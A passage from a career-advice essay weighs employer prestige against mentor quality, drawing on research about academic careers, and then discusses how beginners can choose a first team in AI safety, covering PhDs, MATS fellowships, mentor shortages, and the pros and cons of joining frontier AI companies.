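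His objection is strongest in politics and policy, where outsiders have to decide whom to trust but find it hard to judge the quality of someone's work. It is weaker as a case for prestige itself, because Matheny had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, where he would have gained knowledge and contacts as well as a title. Matheny's career shows the value of senior experience in government, but not how much of that value came from what he learned and how much from how the job looked to others.

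### Where people trained and where they work

Academic careers make it easier to separate the two, because researchers can compare people who trained at one university and work at another. Top universities choose the most promising people, so simple comparisons can exaggerate the importance of prestige. In one such comparison, 47% of a sample of prominent researchers had been at one of the world's top 25 universities early in their careers, compared with an estimated 0.6% of all researchers, according to *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (2023).

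In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019), Way, Morgan and colleagues dealt with this by matching pairs of computer scientists. They had records of 2,453 professors at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. They measured a department's prestige by how well it placed its graduates as professors at other prestigious departments.

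They first compared people who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at different ones. In their first five years as professors, those with the more prestigious doctorate published no more papers than their counterparts, but received 301 more citations on average. Way and colleagues then compared people with similar training and similar early publication records who had gone to work at different departments. Those at the more prestigious one published 5.1 more papers over five years and received 344 more citations. (The median difference was only 112 citations, so a few very large gaps raise the average.)

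A prestigious doctorate therefore seems to bring more attention but no extra output. However, the study may underestimate the benefit of the training. A department that hires someone from a little-known university may have chosen them because they are unusually good, which would hide any advantage that colleagues from prestigious universities had gained from better teaching. The study also included only professors, so it leaves out any help that training gave people in becoming professors. Waldinger found that this help was substantial for German mathematicians, although he measured the quality of a department's professors, not its prestige.

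Prestige matters a great deal for getting the job. *Why so Few, Still?* cites research on about 19,000 academics in computer science, business and history, which found that a quarter of institutions had trained more than 70% of the professors. At most 14% had found a post at a more prestigious institution than the one where they earned their doctorate.

In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) studied 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines and found that those at elite universities publish more, largely because they have more doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to work with. In fields where professors run research groups, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded junior researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth.

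Junior researchers published hardly any more at prestigious universities, with a difference of less than a tenth of a paper a year between the top and bottom tenths. A beginner who joins a famous laboratory helps make its professor productive but shouldn't expect the same boost. However, Zhang and colleagues counted only the papers that juniors wrote with professors while working with them, so a famous laboratory could still help juniors later.

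Outside universities, the name of a previous employer seems to matter little for pay once someone has moved. In *It Ain’t Where You’re From, It’s Where You’re At*, Di Addario, Kline and colleagues separated how the firm Italian workers joined affected their starting pay from how the firm they had left affected it. The effects of the new firms were more than 13 times as variable as those of the old ones. The old employer's name could still help, because if it got someone into a firm that pays well, the higher pay would count as an effect of the new firm. As with the computer scientists, a name is probably valuable mostly for helping someone get the next job.

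### When the name should win

If two teams look equally good, it makes sense to choose the more famous one. It can also be worth accepting a somewhat weaker mentor if the next job depends on the employer's prestige. This is clearest in academia, and one adviser in 80,000 Hours' anonymous series tells people considering a doctorate to pay attention to department rankings for this reason. It is probably also true in policy. Prestige helps most when someone has no other credential, since a second famous employer adds much less than the first.

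A prestigious employer's name is also a more certain benefit than a good manager, because it stays on the CV. The guide's assumptions about turnover imply that someone who takes a job to work with a particular manager has roughly a one in three chance of losing them within three years. The risk is higher in a fast-growing organisation, where the manager may also be promoted. This is a reason to give less weight to a small difference between two managers, and to prefer a team with several good people to one that depends on a single brilliant boss.

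Prestige should count for much less where employers can examine an applicant's work directly, such as a programmer's public code, or where one mentor is clearly much better. In a close case, the applicant can ask two or three people who hire for the next job they want whether the famous name would make the difference in getting an interview. If it wouldn't, the applicant should choose the better mentor.

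## Choosing a first team in AI safety

People looking for a first position in AI safety have to weigh a good mentor against a well-known employer. Experienced mentors are scarce, and the best-known employers are building the AI systems that people in the field worry about. Most people enter technical research, which aims to prevent AI systems from behaving dangerously, through a PhD, a mentored fellowship of a few months, or a job on a research team.

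### A PhD, a fellowship or a job

According to 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research*, the main benefit of a PhD is practice in setting and carrying out your own research agenda. The vast majority of people who lead research have a PhD. But a PhD takes four to six years, often with long stretches of little supervision or feedback, and how much a student learns depends on the supervisor. 80,000 Hours says that some people could learn much more in an engineering or research job in industry than in a PhD, and others much less. Academia and industry vary too much to rank in general, so an applicant has to compare a particular supervisor with a particular manager.

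The review also argues that a PhD is not purely a delay, since doctoral research can be useful in itself and students can leave early. Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that people should treat a PhD as a place to learn and quit if something better comes along. Someone willing to do that risks only a year or two, so concerns about time horizons are a much weaker reason not to start.

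The best-known fellowship is MATS, which pairs newcomers with researchers at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Fellows receive a $19,200 stipend, housing and computing power. Nanda, one of the mentors, writes in his 2025 guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* that people new to his field, which studies the inner workings of AI models, often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months in the programme. He warns that the experience varies wildly with the quality of the mentor.

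A job comes with a manager who needs the work to succeed, and it usually lasts longer than a fellowship. It suits people who already have a skill the team can use. 80,000 Hours thinks that strong software engineers could apply for some research jobs straight away without a background in machine learning, and that they can later become research leads without a PhD.

### What to ask before accepting

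80,000 Hours suggests contacting a prospective supervisor's current and former students and asking them frank questions. It advises people who want research experience before applying for a PhD to look for someone who supervises well and has time for them. The supervisor need not be the most famous professor, though it helps a lot if they regularly publish at top conferences. The advice to find someone with time fits the evidence that students in big groups are more likely to drop out of research.

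An applicant should first ask how much time the mentor will spend with them. An hour a week adds up to about 12 hours over a three-month fellowship and about 240 over a five-year PhD. A PhD student who sees a famous supervisor for half an hour a month gets only 30 hours in five years. Former students can say how often meetings actually took place, how long they waited for comments on drafts and whether a postdoctoral researcher did most of the supervising. Being supervised mostly by a postdoc may be fine, but the applicant should then find out about the postdoc.

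Applicants should also ask who chooses the project. A beginner should probably start on a problem the mentor has already scoped, since Nanda says one of the most valuable things a mentor does is press people to abandon a direction that isn't working. But someone who only carries out the mentor's ideas won't learn to choose their own. Ideally, new people begin with an assigned project and propose the next one themselves. For a PhD, 80,000 Hours warns that students can easily become tied to a topic they have little confidence in, so applicants may want to ask whether anyone in the group has changed topic and how that went.

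Last, an applicant can ask what happened to everyone who joined the team, including those who left early. Nanda has mentored 50 junior researchers, and seven of them now work at major AI companies. An applicant would also want to know about the other 43. Some may be at nonprofits or doing PhDs, which could be just as good, and some may have finished too recently to tell.

Someone choosing a first team can also ask whether future employers would trust a reference from it. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety, and concluded that the strongest evidence for a candidate is having worked with them or hearing about them from a trusted colleague. Generic academic references counted for little because, one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor's reputation therefore matters mainly among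 people who hire in AI safety. A little-known postdoc trusted by three research leads may be a more useful reference than a famous professor none of them knows, if the postdoc has seen enough of the candidate's work to describe it in detail.

### Two people who left their PhDs

Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford when he decided to apply to OpenAI. *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) contrasts his six weeks of preparation with the six years the PhD might have taken.

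80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) describes how Ziegler studied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. He first asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. On Amodei's advice, he and a housemate spent six weeks on the subject full-time. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. They also implemented a handful of important algorithms, taking two to ten days over each, and tested them on simple games before moving to harder ones. At 40 hours a week, the papers would have taken at most a quarter of the time. They spent most of the rest writing and debugging code.

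Amodei's contribution may have taken less than an hour, but he knew exactly what his team needed. The housemate was a fellow learner who could discuss papers and help look for mistakes. Ziegler's case suggests that a short conversation with the right person, plus a good study partner, can sometimes replace a formal mentor. But few people could repeat this in six weeks, because Ziegler already had strong software skills, had earned two degrees from MIT and a place at Stanford, and applied when the field was much smaller.

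Bilal Chughtai accepted a PhD place in cosmology without much idea of what he wanted to do, and left after one week. According to 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, he then took a job that would improve his programming, studied machine learning on the side and did a series of fellowships. He eventually got a job at DeepMind, working with Nanda.

By then Nanda had probably seen a good deal of Chughtai's work. MATS's *Summer 2022*, a page about one of its early programmes, lists a paper by Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda. If that collaboration helped Chughtai get the job, his case illustrates what the hiring managers told MATS. A fellowship gave a future colleague months to judge him, much longer than an interview would have allowed.

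His story is a weak argument against PhDs, since he applied for them again several years later, this time in machine learning. He did avoid spending years on a subject he had chosen by default. Both men, like PayPal, are success stories that 80,000 Hours picked, so they show how these routes can work but not how often they do.

### More applicants than mentors

Most people can't simply choose the best mentor. 80,000 Hours blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting jobs in AI safety research, and the people MATS interviewed agreed. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations prefer people who need little guidance, even when they can afford to hire more staff. This is hardest on beginners, because they need a mentor most and busy mentors are least keen to take them on. A few large organisations, however,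 had enough people to supervise new staff but no permission to hire them.

Fellowships are also very selective. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 2,210 completed applications for the summer 2026 programme, up from 1,296 for the previous programme. About 120 applicants, or one in 18, received offers, and there were about 100 mentors. Part of the increase in applications may have come from a new central application process. People can apply to several fellowships, so an individual's chance of getting into at least one is better than one in 18.

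However, a lack of willing mentors is not the only bottleneck. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, more than MATS could support. The two findings are compatible, because advising a fellow for an hour a week for three months, while MATS pays and houses the fellow, requires much less commitment from a researcher than managing an employee for years. Some willing mentors may also not be good ones, and Nanda cautions that many mentors are not great researchers. More money for fellowships would probably help more beginners get a first mentor, but many would still struggle to find a permanent job afterwards.

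MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This is encouraging, but a programme that accepts one applicant in 18 will take many people who would have found such work anyway. MATS ranks its applicants and keeps a waiting list, so it could learn more by tracking those who narrowly missed a place. The figure also depends on what counts as working in the field. In MATS's 2024 survey of its early alumni, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, but 29% were doing it independently and only 49% had a job or internship.

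In a 2025 survey that asked 123 alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skill. That is true if those categories are added together, but skill was the most common single answer. The survey also overrepresents successful and engaged alumni. The safest conclusion is that a fellowship helps in several ways at once, which makes it a good choice for someone who has neither research experience nor anyone to vouch for them.

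### How AI agents are changing junior work

AI agents, which can write and run code with little supervision, may be making the shortage worse. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that agents now build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when the agent had designed something badly. Juniors often accepted the code unchanged, and someone had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for purely technical tasks and more people with good judgement about what to research.

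Nanda's experience is more hopeful. He found his fellows in one programme much better than those in another six months earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. Both accounts could be right, since an experienced researcher checked his fellows' conclusions every week. Both also date from late 2025, and agents have become considerably more capable since then.

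Junior researchers used to run routine experiments in return for some of a mentor's time. If an AI agent can run them, the mentor has less reason to take on a beginner, and the beginner has fewer easy tasks to learn from. Applicants should therefore ask a prospective team what its newest member did last month and who checked it. A team that makes newcomers explain why an experiment was worth running, and how its results might be misleading, is probably better preparation than one that mostly wants code quickly.

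### What to do without an offer

People who can't find an established mentor can start with a less senior one. PhD students and postdocs answer emails more often than professors, according to 80,000 Hours, and they may have recently struggled with the problems a beginner faces. But anyone who wants to do a PhD will eventually need references from professors too. Nanda adds that collaborators are much easier to find than mentors, and people at the same level can still criticise each other's work.

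Nanda mainly advises people looking for a mentor to do some research first and publish it, even if only as a blog post. This shows that they can motivate themselves and gives the mentor something to judge. He recommends getting an introduction if possible, but says a good cold email can also work.

A common first project is to replicate a published paper. 80,000 Hours advises anyone planning to spend more than about 100 hours on this to get feedback on their choice of paper before starting, perhaps from the organisation they hope to join. A beginner can easily lose a month to a paper that is out of date or needs too much computing power. As a rough test for research engineers, Google DeepMind's safety team once asked whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Now that agents can do much of the coding, a finished replication is probably weaker evidence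 of ability than it was. It can still teach a lot if the person works out for themselves why their results differ from the paper's and writes that up.

An adviser at 80,000 Hours also suggests a year in a job outside AI safety, such as software engineering, for people whose side projects aren't leading anywhere. The adviser thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months. That seems optimistic given the number of applicants, though the adviser has spoken to hundreds of them. The adviser also says that many organisations use paid work tests and grade them anonymously, so people without connections still get hired.

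### A strong team at a frontier company

The advice is hardest to apply when the best team is at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models), such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) is "it's complicated".

80,000 Hours describes these companies as among the best places in the world to learn about AI, with fast-growing, high-performing teams. Their safety researchers may have stronger collaborators, more computing power and access to better models than anyone outside. The people MATS interviewed said that only these companies can study how to build safety measures into a commercial model without making it worse at other things. But jobs doing this work require years of engineering experience and often go to existing staff, so a beginner shouldn't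 expect to get one soon after joining.

The main argument against joining is that most jobs at these companies help them build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours thinks this is true of the great majority of roles, including sales, communications and operations as well as research on more capable models. It isn't persuaded by the reply that someone else would do the job anyway, because the company chose this applicant expecting them to do the work better than the next person. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm.

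An anonymous adviser quoted in a footnote argues for taking such a job temporarily. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on AI capabilities adds only a six-thousandth to that work, and what they learn could later be worth much more to safety. By the same reasoning, one more person in the safety field, which 80,000 Hours estimated at about 300 people in 2022, would add a three-hundredth, or 20 times as much. But a six-thousandth of a very large harm may still be large, and the argument depends on the person later moving to safety work. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument but is wary of it because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

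Several things could prevent that move. High pay and shares that reward staff for staying make it harder to leave. Governments and independent evaluators may distrust a candidate who still has a financial stake in a company they are supposed to judge. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours thinks a company could still put pressure on former staff.

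Colleagues may also change a person's views. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that staff can come to take the risks less seriously just because those around them do. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and adds that colleagues can also change someone's mind with good arguments. But it can be hard to tell whether you have been persuaded or have just conformed. Someone who learns research judgement from a team will probably also pick up some of its opinions about the company. If young people learn most from those around them, as the German wage data suggest, they may also be the most easily influenced, though the wage data don't measure that.

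80,000 Hours says that whether to work at a frontier AI company depends on the role. It recommends some jobs aimed directly at reducing risk, such as alignment research and protecting models from theft, and advises people to avoid most others unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. Even the recommended jobs can have mixed effects. Daniel Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI building GPT-3 and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, according to his staff profile at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours counts the training method as an alignment technique, but says it arguably sped up the whole field. Ziegler later spent two years at Redwood Research and then joined METR, so a job at a frontier company needn't keep someone there.

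Critics think 80,000 Hours is still too trusting. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, an essay for software engineers, argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning smarter-than-human AI and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. It adds that a binding agreement might stop researchers from taking an important discovery outside the company. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an announcement of a video series, says the advice gave the most ethically motivated people "a green light to go for the companies" when they might otherwise have accepted academic salaries. The commenter thinks this weakened universities as independent critics and advisers to governments, and wants 80,000 Hours to flag these jobs or list them separately on its job board.

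The distinction between roles only partly answers these objections. It answers them well for someone about to join a sales team. But a safety researcher is as exposed as anyone to the influence of colleagues' opinions and valuable shares, and the commenter is concerned about the combined effect of many people's choices that each look reasonable. The essay claims too much if it means that no safety work at these companies is worthwhile, because research that a company publishes can help people elsewhere. An applicant can at least ask how much of a team's recent work outsiders can read.

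80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs that advance AI capabilities. In the 2023 version of its review, it guessed that many of these jobs, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could be beneficial. When a reader asked which company to choose, it had no confident view. In the 2024 version, it warned much more firmly against most roles and listed specific concerns about OpenAI, including the departure of senior safety staff. In the 2026 guide, it covers the subject only briefly, gives the same main arguments on each side, and calls the question difficult. It is more enthusiastic about start-ups that apply existing AI to important problems, which offer some of the same learning without advancing the technology. The detailed comparison of companies is now more than two years old, so applicants will need to research any particular employer themselves.

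A beginner's decision depends largely on what other offers they have. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood, and some university groups also have strong researchers, and 80,000 Hours says they generally have fewer of these drawbacks. If one of them offers a mentor who is about as good, it is the better choice. If the company's team is clearly better and its work aims to reduce risk, taking the job is reasonable, with some precautions. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, spending time with other safety researchers and saving enough to be able to quit. It also warns that companies have steered applicants for safety roles towards other jobs, so applicants should get the team and manager confirmed before signing. Before starting, they could also write down what would make them leave and give a copy to a friend who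 doesn't work there.
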